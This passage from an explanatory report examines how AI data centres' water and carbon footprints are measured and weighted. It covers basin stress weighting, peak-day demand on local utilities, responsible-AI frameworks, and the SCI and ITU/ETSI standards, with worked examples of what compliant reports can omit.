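2. Find the river basin in which the data centre stands, using Aqueduct, the World Resources Institute's map of water risk.
3. Choose a stress factor. For a short-lived workload this is the basin's current stress. For a building it is a weighted average of the stress in 2019, 2030, 2050 and 2080.
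4. Multiply the total litres by the stress factor. The product is the *adjusted water impact*.

The weights in the third step come from discounting, which economists use to give later effects less weight than earlier ones. Each year's weight starts as 1 ÷ (1 + discount rate)ⁿ, where n is the number of years after 2019, and the four weights are then scaled to add up to 1. The last column below applies them to an invented basin whose stress rises from 0.3 in 2019 to 0.4, 0.7 and then 1.0.

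| Discount rate | Weight of 2019 | 2030 | 2050 | 2080 | Stress factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 34% | 29% | 22% | 15% | 0.52 |
| 3% | 44% | 32% | 17% | 7% | 0.45 |
| 7% | 62% | 29% | 8% | 1% | 0.37 |

Compared with a second basin where water stress stays at 0.5 throughout, the first is the better site at a discount rate of 3 or 7 per cent and the worse site at 1.4 per cent. Hydrological data cannot be used to determine which rate is right. Wu and colleagues use 3 per cent, following a 1974 US water law. They note that some economists defend 1.4 per cent out of duty to future generations, and that US federal budgeting often uses 7 per cent. Even at 3 per cent, a quarter of the weight falls on 2050 and 2080, when a data centre that opened in 2019 would be 31 and 61 years old. Operators would probably have replaced its cooling system by then, if the building was still in use.

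#### What happened when Wu and colleagues applied it

For the first test, Wu and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open Chinese language model, on a server with one Nvidia H100 chip. The models had 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the internal values set in training. They sent each model requests sampled from real conversations, found the request rate at which it worked fastest, and measured how much power the chip and the host processor drew. They then calculated what each request would have consumed at Microsoft's data-centre locations.

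The adjusted impact per request was over 1,000 times higher in Quincy, Washington, than at low-stress sites. Location could matter more than model size, since the 7-billion-parameter model in Wyoming could have a higher impact than the 32-billion-parameter model in Illinois. From January to March, a request had less impact in Arizona than in Wyoming, but during Arizona's dry months of April to June it could have twice the impact or more.

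Most of the 1,000-fold gap comes from the stress factor. By Li and colleagues' figures, a kilowatt-hour of computing consumes only about three times as many litres in Washington as in Iowa, the location with the lowest stress. The ratio is so large mainly because Iowa's stress is so low. If Iowa's stress were half as high, the ratio would double, but nothing would change for anyone in Washington.

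The Washington result also exposes a flaw in the fourth step. SCARF multiplies *all* the water by the stress in the data centre's own basin, including the water consumed at power plants, which may draw on other rivers. About 92 per cent of the Washington total is off-site water on Li and colleagues' figures, much of it evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. A better formula would weight each volume where the consumption takes place:

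- SCARF: (on-site water + off-site water) × stress at the data centre
- By basin: on-site water × stress at the data centre + off-site water × stress at the power plants

Suppose a job consumes 1 litre on site, where water stress is 0.8, and 10 litres at power plants on a river where it is 0.1. SCARF gives 8.8, while weighting each volume by its own basin's stress gives 1.8. If the two stress values are swapped, SCARF gives 1.1 and basin weighting gives 8.1, so SCARF's error can make a site look either better or worse than it is.

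Iglesias Blanco and colleagues avoid this problem. They trace a site's electricity, including imports, to the zones that generated it, and multiply the water used for generation in each zone by that zone's AWARE factor for the month. But they leave out on-site water, and an electricity zone can be as large as a country. A full account would need to combine their treatment of electricity with SCARF's treatment of cooling.

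The second test covered Google's US data centres. Sites in medium-stress basins (0.1 to 0.4) had more than twice the adjusted impact of those in high-stress basins (above 0.4) because they consumed so much more water. Georgia and the Carolinas, for example, had a much higher adjusted impact than Texas. Choosing a less water-stressed region does not guarantee a smaller impact if the operator evaporates a lot of water there.

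The ranking of individual sites is less reliable. Google publishes water consumption by site but not energy, so Wu and colleagues took the largest power capacity listed for any data centre within 100 miles and assumed that Google's site ran at 70 per cent of it. The estimates of off-site water use therefore depend on other companies' data centres. Rankings also changed with the discount rate. One Nevada site had a lower impact than one in Virginia when the rate gave the future heavy weight, but a higher impact when it gave the future less.

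Wu and colleagues also applied SCARF to Intel's chip factories and found a higher impact in Arizona than in Oregon, even though the Arizona factories consumed less water. Their volumes need checking, because they give 18.2 billion litres a year for one Oregon plant but only 9.6 billion for Intel's consumption worldwide.

### The hottest day of the year

Stress factors describe rivers and aquifers, not the treatment plants, pumps and pipes that deliver their water. A town with plenty of water in its river can still be unable to supply a data centre because this infrastructure is too small. Researchers have mostly overlooked this limit. In *Estimating data center water use*, Masanet (2026) reviewed 31 studies and found that 40 per cent included some analysis of water stress or scarcity, but only one quantified peak demand.

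Utilities have to build for the day of highest demand, so *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares water users by *peaking factor*, the water used on the busiest day divided by the daily average.

| User | Peaking factor |
|---|---|
| Typical users other than data centres, taken together | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Data centre with cooling towers, Phoenix | At least 2.2 |
| Data centre that evaporates water mainly in summer, Iowa | At least 6.5 |
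| Data centres served by one Virginia utility, 2024 | 10 |
| Planned AI data centre, Wisconsin | Over 30 |

The Wisconsin operator expects to need cooling water for at most 480 hours a year. Its use would average about 87,000 litres a day, or 32 million litres a year, which is very little for a large data centre. But the operator has asked for 2.6 million litres a day, and the utility must keep that capacity ready all year. Cooling designs that save water over the year can therefore have the highest peaking factors, which an annual WUE does not reflect.

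Some of these factors are probably too high. Operators often request more water than they expect to use in case of extreme heat, and the Wisconsin factor is such a request divided by expected average use. Han and colleagues estimated the Phoenix and Iowa factors from monthly data and a standard adjustment. The Virginia factor of 10 is more reliable because it comes from the utility's measurements.

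Most American towns have little spare capacity to treat water. In the latest national survey, from 2006, water systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people could treat an average of 3.2 million litres a day more than their peak demand. Han and colleagues estimate that evaporative cooling for 100 megawatts of computing, a modest size for a new AI site, requires 1.9 to 9.5 million litres a day. Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, calculated that the burden at ten US sites ranged from 0.2 to 134 per cent of the host community's capacity.

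Basin stress does not always reflect the pressure that peak use puts on a local water utility. Iowa had the lowest stress of the Microsoft locations in the SCARF test. Yet in 2022 the water utility in West Des Moines, Iowa, said it would consider further data centres only if they could greatly reduce their peak use.

An account that covers local supply needs a separate entry for peak-day withdrawal, next to the community's unused capacity. The entry uses withdrawal rather than consumption because the pipes have to carry all the water, including the part that comes back as wastewater. Multiplying the peak by a water-stress or AWARE factor would not help, because neither measures a treatment plant's capacity.

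### Who pays for the pipes?

In 2025, a data-centre project in Newton County, Georgia, requested about 23 million litres of water a day, which could have used up the county's surplus. "We just don't have the water," a water authority representative said. Han and colleagues report that upgrades for new industrial demand and future growth could raise local water rates by 33 per cent in two years, compared with about 2 per cent in a normal year. Data centres would cause only part of the increase, and outside funding could reduce it, but without that funding households would be paying for capacity they did not ask for.

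A planned data centre in Virginia would receive 7.6 million litres of water a day at first and up to 30 million when complete, about 30 times as much as the town's largest current user, a bottling plant. The developer is expected to pay for the necessary works, which would cost roughly $300 million. Payment would not remove the conflict over water, because the later expansion, according to county records, "will impair economic and other development opportunities" in places that depend on the same supply. The water authority would have to find new sources decades earlier than planned, and bringing one into service can take 20 years.

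Operators have a reasonable case for cooling with water. One large technology company says evaporative cooling at its Louisiana sites will cut electricity demand by 25 to 35 per cent when the grid is most strained. It has promised up to $400 million for local water infrastructure and says it will use only "verified surplus water". In Leesburg, Virginia, another company agreed to pay $25 million for improvements so that local ratepayers would not bear the cost. If a town refuses to supply water, the operator may install dry coolers, which add to the grid's summer peak and shift part of the burden to people elsewhere.

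Data centres' water use is a matter of social responsibility as well as hydrology, because people all over the world use an AI service, while the residents of one county may pay for a larger treatment plant or lose capacity that could have served new homes. A figure for litres per response includes neither effect, even when weighted for scarcity. The Water Foundation, which supports communities' right to refuse data centres, says they are more likely to be near communities of colour, which already suffer more than their share of pollution.

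Many communities do refuse data centres. By the Water Foundation's count, local campaigns in the United States led to the cancellation of 20 projects, worth more than $41 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Water was one reason, along with electricity demand, noise, tax breaks and objections to AI itself. Residents often have to argue about water without knowing how much capacity is reserved for a data centre, which is the most relevant figure, because operators and utilities frequently treat it as a business secret.

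## What do responsible-AI frameworks say about water and carbon?

None of the main responsible-AI frameworks requires anyone to publish water or carbon figures, and only one of those written specifically for AI lists water use as an environmental impact. A duty to publish these figures would fit the frameworks, because developers who follow them are already expected to consider people who never use their systems.

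UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has the widest international backing. The UN agency's member states adopted it in November 2021. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, set out its AI Principles in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and last revised them in 2024. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI issued its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019.

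The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a supplement for generative AI, called a profile, in 2024. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and auditors can certify companies against it. The table also includes the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Digital Technologies and the Environment* (2025), an environmental text that covers AI systems.

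| Text | What it names | Does it ask for a figure? | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, 2021 | Carbon, energy, raw materials | No, only for an assessment | States and companies |
| OECD AI Principles, 2024 revision | Only "environmental sustainability" and "natural environments" | No | Everyone involved with AI |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Energy, resource use | Asks about ways to measure impact, but sets no metric | Developers and users of AI systems |
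| NIST framework, 2023 | Only environmental impact in general | No, only for assessment and documentation | Organisations that adopt it |
| NIST generative-AI profile, 2024 | Carbon, energy, water | Yes, measured or estimated, but not necessarily published | Organisations that adopt it |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | Greenhouse gases, natural resources | No | The organisation seeking certification |
| OECD on digital technologies, 2025 | Greenhouse gases, energy, water, rare earths | Encourages regular reporting | Governments, and companies at their urging |

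UNESCO goes furthest in saying what should follow an assessment. It says member states should ensure that developers favour methods that use less data, energy and other resources, and that where the environmental damage is disproportionate, "AI should not be used". But it does not define disproportionate damage or say how to measure it. UNESCO calls for international standards with "measurable, testable levels" for safety and transparency, but does not repeat this call in its chapter on the environment. States apply the whole text voluntarily.

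The OECD AI Principles treat the environment mainly as something AI can help. The 2024 revision added environmental sustainability to a list of outcomes that people should pursue with AI. The accountability principle lists risks including bias, security, privacy and labour rights, but not environmental harm. A company could therefore follow the principles by using AI to monitor forests without measuring the environmental impact of its own data centres. The OECD's 2025 text is much more specific, calling on governments to assess energy, emissions and water over the whole life cycle, and to encourage companies to measure and report their impact.

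*Societal and environmental well-being*, from the European research project PANELFIT, quotes the EU expert group as counting the environment among the stakeholders in an AI system. PANELFIT's *Ethical principles* describes the main measure as critically examining resource use and energy consumption during training. That leaves out the energy used to answer users, which now makes up most of the total. In its broader trial checklist, the expert group asked developers whether they had a way to measure the environmental impact of development, deployment and use, and gave the type of energy used by data centres as an example. A developer whose data centres run on hydropower could give a good answer and still have a very large water footprint.

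Unlike the other frameworks, NIST's generative-AI profile covers water. It suggests that organisations measure or estimate the energy and water used in training, adapting and running models, and check whether carbon offsets work. Organisations can follow these suggestions without publishing the results. NIST may also cut the framework's environmental content, because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing the framework's references to climate change.

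ISO/IEC 42001 mentions greenhouse gases and natural resources in its guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on society. However, a certified organisation chooses its own objectives, so its certificate shows that it has a management process but does not show that its footprint is small or even known.

Large developers tend to address water and carbon outside their responsible-AI rules. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 has six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Google's AI Principles, revised in 2025, have three headings, none of which concerns the environment. Both companies publish company-wide totals for water and carbon in separate environmental reports. Someone reviewing a new model under either set of principles would have no particular reason to ask what resources it uses.

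### From a principle to a decision

Under UNESCO's recommendation, a public authority should first ask whether AI is appropriate for a task, such as answering residents' questions, and then which method to use. It should also carry out an *ethical impact assessment*, a review of a system's likely benefits and harms that covers the environment and gives citizens a say.

If the chatbot gives 5 million short answers a year at 0.3 watt-hours each, including the data centre's overhead, it uses 1,500 kilowatt-hours. At US average rates, that means about half a tonne of CO2e and 5,000 to 7,000 litres of water, counting both on-site and off-site use. One household uses that much water in about five or six days, by a rule of thumb that Raza and colleagues quote.

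This chatbot's footprint is no reason to reject it, and a long environmental assessment would waste the council's time, though a proposal to build a data centre in the same city would deserve one. A workable procedure needs a threshold below which a rough estimate is enough, but none of the frameworks in the table sets one.

The council can get better numbers through procurement. BSR, an organisation that advises companies on sustainability, suggests that buyers ask AI suppliers for:

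- the energy and emissions attributable to the service
- the calculation method and what it leaves out
- the location of the data centres and the source of their electricity
- water use and cooling practices
- plans to reduce these impacts

These questions omit water used at power plants, but a buyer who knows the location and energy use can estimate it from the water intensity of the region's electricity. A single council has little power to make a large supplier answer, so BSR runs a working group in which companies explore shared demands. The OECD's 2025 text also calls for environmental criteria in public procurement. *Energy and resource efficiency*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, points buyers to guidelines on greener AI and describes the EU AI Act's voluntary codes of conduct on the subject.

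Someone also has to be responsible for the answers. UNESCO suggests that organisations consider appointing an independent AI ethics officer to oversee impact assessments and audits. BSR suggests that sustainability staff work with the responsible-AI committee and the IT, procurement and product teams. They need to cooperate because sustainability staff usually know the company's annual totals, while engineers know which model runs on which chips. But if five teams share the job, each can assume that another has asked the supplier for the figures. Giving one named person the power to delay a purchase or launch until the figures arrive would make that less likely.

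### Proposals for reporting

The broadest proposal is in the National Engineering Policy Centre's *Engineering Responsible AI* (2025), which recommends that the UK consider requiring data centres to report their energy use and sources, carbon emissions, power usage effectiveness (PUE), and water consumption, withdrawal and sources. It does not list water used at power plants, but outsiders could estimate this from the energy data.

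Under the centre's proposals, data centres would also report how much of their computing goes to each type of work, using a measurement standard that countries would first have to develop. This would help separate AI from email and banking, which cannot be done from companies' annual totals. Developers would report the energy, carbon and water used to create and run each AI service, and would have to publish model cards that inform users about environmental impact. Public bodies would include an environmental account in business cases and research bids. The centre pointed to European guidance for these accounts, which was then in preparation and has since been published as *Environmentally sustainable Artificial Intelligence*.

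The centre also wants data centres to use no drinking water for cooling and to meet ambitious PUE targets. These requirements can conflict, because an operator without access to reclaimed water may have to install dry coolers, which usually raise PUE. The centre does not rank the two, so a planner would have to decide which to prioritise. It acknowledges that new requirements could discourage companies from building in the UK in the short term, but notes that EU law already imposes many of them.

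#### Water in model cards

Raza and colleagues prefer a voluntary scheme they call Data and Impact Accounting. Each open model's card would include its estimated water use in litres, or the data centre's WUE, alongside energy and carbon details. Model-sharing websites would add up the results for each model family and display the totals on a public dashboard. Raza and colleagues want major open models to come with such reports by 2027.

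Most people who adapt an open model rent their computing and cannot find out the data centre's water usage effectiveness (WUE). The scheme lets them use a regional default, labelled with its quality and uncertainty, or state that no data is available. A default is better than a blank for estimating a rough total across thousands of models. But the default is the same for a data centre that uses 0.9 litres per kilowatt-hour and a nearby one that uses 0.05, so it gives developers no reason to choose the one that uses less water.

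Raza and colleagues also expect the scheme to reduce computing, because developers could check whether someone had already made the adapted model they need. They estimate that reporting would cut redundant work on adapted models by 15 to 30 per cent, or by 30 to 50 per cent once it became a community norm. They compare the larger cut to the effect of conference checklists on how fully researchers describe their experiments. The comparison is weak because describing an experiment is much easier for researchers than giving one up.

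The saving would also be small for the documented models. The known versions of Llama 3 took less than 1 per cent as much computing as the original, so even halving that would save little. The case for the scheme is stronger if there are many thousands of undocumented versions, and the dashboard would help establish whether there are.

#### A label graded on carbon

Mozafari proposes that AI papers include an environmental impact statement, much as they already include ethics statements. His minimum dataset includes total energy, but water usage effectiveness only "if available". An online calculator turns the inputs into a label from A to E, like the energy label on a refrigerator. The most carbon-efficient 15 per cent of a reference group of workloads get an A, and the least efficient 15 per cent get an E.

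The label shows litres of water, but the grade depends only on carbon, measured as CO2e per billion arithmetic operations for training and per thousand tokens for answering users. A developer who moved a workload from Texas to Washington state could get a better grade while using six times as much water. Grading by the token also favours wordy models. If one model takes 2,000 tokens to answer a question and another takes 500, both can get the same grade even though the first emits four times as much per answer.

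Mozafari's examples are hard to reconcile with the grading rule. A laboratory in Montréal and a university cluster both start at C and improve to B. They use the same type of chip, but before the improvements the cluster emits about 475 grams of CO2e per chip-hour and the laboratory about 6. They could deserve the same grade only if the cluster's chips did about 80 times as much computing per hour. The laboratory's settings were inefficient, but fixing them cut its running time by only 35 per cent.

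Mozafari warns against using the label to penalise researchers. Someone in a country that burns a lot of coal may get a poor grade however carefully they work, so he recommends showing the grade with its regional context. He also discourages "grid shopping", in which a researcher moves a job to a cleaner grid without reducing total emissions. But this would still improve the grade, unless the grade is calculated using the same carbon intensity for every grid. Publishing energy per task next to the grade would show how much of a good result came from the researcher's own choices.

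#### Routing by water stress

*Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* proposes SustainAI, a system meant to use water estimates to route requests as well as to inform users. It estimates the water for each request, weights it by local water stress and sends the request to the data centre with the lowest score. To avoid overloading one site, it sends no data centre more than 30 per cent of the latest 50 requests. Users would see the estimated water use before submitting a prompt.

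The research team tested the idea with five small open models. Each model judged whether 654 videos contained misinformation about mental health, while the team measured the power drawn by the chip. The team then simulated sending the requests to nine real data-centre sites in five countries. SustainAI cut stress-weighted water use by 64 to 65 per cent compared with using each site in turn. Sending every request to the least water-stressed site would have cut it by 84 per cent.

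The number of litres did not change, because the team assumed that every site uses 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour. The whole saving comes from the weights, which the team chose to run from 1 in an unstressed basin to 11 in the most stressed. With a sensitivity factor of 1 instead of 2, the top weight would be 6 and the saving would be smaller. The simulation also has the opposite gap to Mozafari's label, because it leaves out power-plant water and carbon. SustainAI could therefore send work to a data centre with a much dirtier electricity supply.

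The study also measures water use per *correct* answer. About a third of the 3,270 answers were wrong, and the water used to produce them yielded nothing useful. The least accurate model used 0.26 millilitres per correct answer, roughly twice as much as the others.

Water use per correct answer can also mislead. The most accurate model scored 83 per cent by answering "no" to almost every video, and it found only 4 of the 113 that contained misinformation. It was nearly useless for the task, yet its water use per correct answer was only slightly higher than that of the other small models.

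### Does the environment belong in responsible AI?

The main argument for including water and carbon in responsible-AI frameworks is that AI's environmental harms fall largely on people who did not choose them. Raza and colleagues describe the atmosphere and fresh water as a commons, a shared resource that each user has reason to overuse because most of the harm falls on others. AI ethics already covers this kind of harm. Someone wrongly rejected by a hiring system did not choose the system either, and few people would call that a matter for employment law alone. The residents of Newton County, Georgia, whose water authority could not spare the water a data centre requested, are in a similar position.

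*Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* draws on care ethics, a school of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another. In this view, a developer should consider which communities carry the environmental burden as well as its size.

The opposing view is that general environmental law and resource prices would work better than rules specific to AI. Evaporating a litre of water depletes a river equally whether it is used for a chatbot or a brewery, so a rule for AI alone would miss most of the problem. A carbon tax collected at the power plant reaches every user of electricity without requiring model cards. Developers could then find the cheapest ways to cut emissions themselves, and no one would have to agree on how to measure a prompt's footprint.

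However, a carbon price might not change much. At $100 a tonne, the carbon from a million median Gemini prompts would cost about $9, even using the higher location-based figure. Training Meta's Llama 3.1, which emitted 8,930 tonnes, would cost about $900,000 more, which a large technology company could easily afford. Supporters of pricing don't see this as an objection, because if a company pays for all the harm it causes and still goes ahead, the benefit was probably worth it.

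That reply holds only if the price covers all the harm. Many countries have no carbon price, or one well below $100. Water utilities usually charge for treating and delivering water, not for its scarcity. At an illustrative $2 per thousand litres, the planned data centre in Wisconsin would pay $64,000 a year for its 32 million litres, which is very little for a reserved capacity of 2.6 million litres a day. The utility could charge for the capacity itself, but that reform of water pricing would not need a responsible-AI framework.

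Raza and colleagues also discuss the objection that AI's footprint is too small to be worth targeting. They report that data centres use 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, while transport produces 23 per cent of emissions. Comparing emissions in both cases would strengthen the objection, because the United Nations University's estimate for all data centres in 2025, 189 million tonnes, is only about 0.5 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions from energy. Raza and colleagues reply that AI is growing quickly, that early action is cheaper, and that water shortages are local, however small AI's global share. The point about water is more convincing because it holds even if AI's growth slows.

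Raza and colleagues are less convincing on whether voluntary reporting works. They accept that research has found little effect of voluntary carbon disclosure on emissions, but answer that transparency has to come first, as it did with nutrition labels and fuel-economy ratings. However, governments made both compulsory. Critics also worry that reporting would burden small developers. Raza and colleagues reply that their scheme is optional and accepts rough estimates, but it would not be optional for everyone, because they also want funding agencies to require environmental statements for research that needs a lot of computing.

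Law and pricing are the stronger tools for reducing total emissions and protecting a river basin, because they apply to everyone and do not depend on goodwill. They are less suited to judging a particular use of AI. A water regulator can limit how much water a data centre takes from a river, but does not assess whether a smaller model would have done the same work or whether the task needed AI at all. UNESCO's recommendation puts those questions to the people who choose the system, who need energy, carbon and water figures to answer them.

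## Which measurement standards exist, and what do they require for each footprint?

The footprints of two AI suppliers can be compared only if both were calculated in the same way. Published standards now set out a common method for carbon. For water, computing standards cover data centres but not the AI systems that run in them, and none of the main standards for AI systems requires a water figure.

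A few organisations have written most of these texts. The Green Software Foundation, an industry body whose steering members include Google, Microsoft and Siemens, publishes Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) and an extension for AI, and has started work on an equivalent for water. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, adopted SCI and published a survey of AI's environmental aspects. ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, and ETSI, a European standards body, jointly wrote guidelines for assessing AI systems. ISO and IEC also publish a standard for data-centre water use, which CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, adapted for Europe. All these texts are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

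| Text | Status | Carbon | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCI (ISO/IEC 21031) | International standard since 2024 | Required | No place in the score |
| SCI for AI | Ratified by the Green Software Foundation, December 2025 | Required | No place in the score |
| ITU-T L.1801 and ETSI ES 204 135 | ITU text in force since February 2026; ETSI text put to a vote in April 2026 | Required | Optional |
| ISO/IEC TR 20226 | Technical report, July 2025 | Possible metrics | Possible metrics |
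| ISO/IEC 30134-9 and EN 50600-4-9 | Published in 2022 | Outside their scope | Water per kilowatt-hour of computing |
| Software Water Intensity (SWI) | Begun in May 2026, still at the pre-draft stage | Outside its scope | Planned |

### Carbon per unit of useful work

The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification* gives one formula for any software, from a phone app to a large cloud service:

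- SCI = (operational emissions + embodied emissions) per functional unit
- Operational emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the local grid
- Embodied emissions = hardware total × share of its lifespan reserved × share of its capacity reserved

The functional unit can be anything such as a user, a request or a training run. In the specification's example, making a device emits 1,000 kilograms and the device lasts four years, so reserving it for an hour adds about 28 grams. Software that reserves only a quarter of the device's processors for that hour would add about 7 grams.

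The energy term covers all the hardware the software reserves, even when idle. Under the specification, the energy figure should also include the data centre's overhead, usually through PUE.

Offsets, renewable-energy certificates and power purchase agreements (contracts to buy electricity from a particular producer) do not lower the SCI score. A developer can lower it only by using less energy, using less hardware or switching to cleaner electricity, and the score can never reach zero. This makes SCI harder than a market-based figure to lower without cutting emissions. But a company that pays for a new wind farm may get no credit, even if the farm displaces coal.

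Two correct scores for the same software can still differ because the current version lets users choose between the grid's average carbon intensity and its marginal intensity, meaning the intensity of the plants that would meet extra demand. In the north-western United States, the average was 288 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2023. If gas plants met the extra demand, the marginal intensity could be about 490 grams, which would raise the operational part of the score by 70 per cent.

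The ISO edition may be stricter, since the relevant clause in ISO/IEC (2024) is headed "location-based marginal carbon intensity". According to the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification Achieves ISO Standard Status*, ISO adopted version 1.0, and the Foundation has since published version 1.1. Anyone reporting a score should therefore give the version and the type of intensity used.

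SCI has no term for water, so a change can improve the score even if it increases water use. The specification lists moving software to a region with cleaner electricity as a way to improve the score. Moving from Texas to Washington state, or switching from dry coolers to evaporative cooling in Texas, would improve the score but increase water use.

### Separate scores for providers and consumers

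SCI for AI applies this formula to AI systems. According to the Green Software Foundation's *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?*, more than 20 organisations took part in the workshops that shaped SCI for AI. They found that existing metrics covered only training or only use, and that none had a route to certification.

The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* calls on providers to disclose two scores: a provider score for developing, training and deploying a model, and a consumer score for running and monitoring it. The split is meant to match responsibility, because a developer decides how to train a model, while a business building a service on it decides how often to call it and how long the answers should be.

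The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) lists the functional units. The consumer score is in grams of CO2e per token (a word or piece of a word) for language models, per image for image generators, and per workflow for agents. For the provider score, a developer chooses among emissions per arithmetic operation, per training token and per parameter.

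Each provider unit can look favorable even as total emissions rise. If a developer doubles a model's parameters and training emissions rise by half, emissions per parameter fall by a quarter. Emissions per operation can stay low even if many of the operations were unnecessary. The Foundation partly addresses this by asking providers to distinguish a model's total parameters from those it uses for each token. Publishing total training emissions as well would remove most of the ambiguity.

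The two scores also can't be added, because one might be in grams per parameter and the other in grams per token. A customer who wants to know how much training adds to each answer needs the total training emissions and a forecast of how many answers the model will give. The Green Software Foundation's *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint with Purpose* argues that the early stages "often dwarf" the emissions from use. That can be true of a model that few people use, but industry estimates attribute most machine-learning computing to running models.

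The project's timeline gives the second quarter of 2026 for submission to ISO and lists no approval, so the parent specification is still the ISO standard that companies can cite. The Foundation acknowledges that nobody has to verify the scores and that hardware makers rarely publish the data needed for the embodied part. It suggests that the bodies writing future European standards add water, electronic waste and supply-chain emissions.

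### A life cycle assessment with one compulsory category

ITU and ETSI took a broader approach, applying life cycle assessment to AI. ITU's *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems* (Recommendation L.1801, 2026) and ETSI's *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026) have the same technical content.

The assessment divides an AI system's life into four stages:

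1. Raw materials, for the hardware.
2. Production, which includes making the hardware and designing, testing and first training the model.
3. Use, which includes deployment, answering users, later retraining and cooling.
4. End of life, for the hardware, the model and its data.

ETSI defines "embodied" emissions more broadly than SCI does. It counts emissions from every stage except use, including the model's initial training, while SCI's embodied term covers only hardware. SCI for AI assigns deployment to the provider, whereas ETSI places it in the use stage and recommends that reports explain where they count it.

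For text, ETSI suggests a functional unit that states the number of prompt tokens, generated tokens and "thinking" tokens, which some models produce while working out an answer. This is much more precise than "a prompt". Quality is harder to include. ETSI asks practitioners to define it from the system's own requirements, but notes that good text could mean text that is readable, grammatical, interesting or accurate.

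ETSI requires practitioners to test their results for uncertainty and sensitivity to assumptions, which SCI does not. They must also report training separately, with initial training and later retraining listed apart. If several products use the same underlying model, practitioners divide its training footprint according to the expected number of requests and derived models. ETSI advises caution with these forecasts because growth in AI use could make them wrong.

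Climate change is the only impact category that the ETSI standard requires in every assessment. Practitioners decide whether to add others, such as water, land or minerals, based on the system and the purpose of the study. ETSI recommends including several, and it describes water use well, covering cooling, electricity generation and hardware production. But because water is optional, a report can omit it and still claim full compliance. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) appears only in an annex of example data.

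ETSI's rule for electricity is nearly the opposite of SCI's. ETSI says practitioners should use market-based carbon data where they are known, and local grid averages otherwise. It considers data more accurate when they reflect the electricity a company has deliberately chosen. Someone who compares an SCI score with an L.1801 result could therefore mistake a difference in accounting for a difference between two models.

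ETSI also covers the effects of *using* AI, such as a change in how programmers write and test code. For these effects, it uses a method from an earlier ITU standard that calculates only greenhouse gases. Practitioners should list water and other consequences, but the method provides no way to quantify them. An assessment could therefore credit an AI system with avoiding emissions in another industry without giving a figure for the water that industry saves or loses.

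### One chatbot under two standards

A hypothetical chatbot shows how much a compliant report can omit. Its developer trains a 50-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, using 1 million kilowatt-hours of computing energy. The model answers 16 billion requests over its lifetime. Each request involves 500 tokens and uses 0.25 watt-hours, so answering them all takes another 4 million kilowatt-hours.

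Everything runs in one data centre with a PUE of 1.2 and a WUE of 1.6 litres per kilowatt-hour. The local grid emits 350 grams of CO2e and consumes 5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. The hardware's embodied carbon is 40 tonnes for training and 160 tonnes for use. The operator has contracts that cover all its electricity with wind power, which emits 12 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour.

Under SCI for AI, the contracts make no difference:

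- Consumer score: (4,000,000 kWh × 1.2 × 350 g + 160 tonnes) ÷ 8 trillion tokens = 0.23 grams per thousand tokens
- Provider score: (1,000,000 kWh × 1.2 × 350 g + 40 tonnes) ÷ 50 billion parameters = 9.2 milligrams per parameter

An L.1801 report could use one 500-token response as its functional unit and include a share of training. If the report uses the grid average for electricity, total emissions are 2,300 tonnes, or 0.14 grams per response. If it uses the wind contracts, which ETSI's rule favours, electricity accounts for only 72 tonnes and the same chatbot's reported total drops to 272 tonnes, or 0.017 grams per response, about an eighth as much.

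The water calculation uses the same energy data:

- On-site water: 5,000,000 kWh × 1.6 = 8 million litres
- Off-site water: 5,000,000 kWh × 1.2 × 5 = 30 million litres

That is 38 million litres at the grid average, or 2.4 millilitres per response, not counting water used to make the chips. Neither standard requires the developer to publish any of this water use.

| Part of the footprint | Amount | SCI for AI | L.1801 |
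|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon from electricity | 2,100 tonnes at the grid average, 72 with contracts | Grid figure | Contract figure preferred |
| Carbon from hardware | 200 tonnes | Included | Included |
| Training | 460 tonnes at the grid average, hardware included | Separate provider score | Included and also reported separately |
| On-site water | 8 million litres | Absent | Optional |
| Off-site water | 30 million litres | Absent | Optional |
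| Water used to make hardware | Unknown | Absent | Optional |

The omission can change a buyer's choice. Suppose a second supplier runs the same model on the same grid in a dry-cooled building with a PUE of 1.35 and a WUE of 0.05. Its consumer score is 0.26 grams per thousand tokens, 11 per cent worse than the first supplier's. But it takes 0.25 million litres from the local supply rather than 8 million, and its total water use is lower, at 34 million litres. A council in a dry region that saw only the SCI scores would probably choose the wrong supplier.

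### What WUE means in data-centre standards

The on-site part of this calculation depends on WUE, which has had several definitions. The Green Grid's 2011 version has a site form and a source form, which adds off-site water. ISO/IEC 30134-9, which made WUE an international standard in 2022, counts only the water consumed during a data centre's operation, so it excludes water used to make servers.

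CENELEC's *Water Usage Effectiveness* (2022), known as EN 50600-4-9, is based on the ISO and IEC text. It defines three categories of WUE, so an operator who quotes the standard should also give the category. The annex on "water significance" is normative (part of the rules), while the annex with water factors for different energy sources is informative (guidance only).

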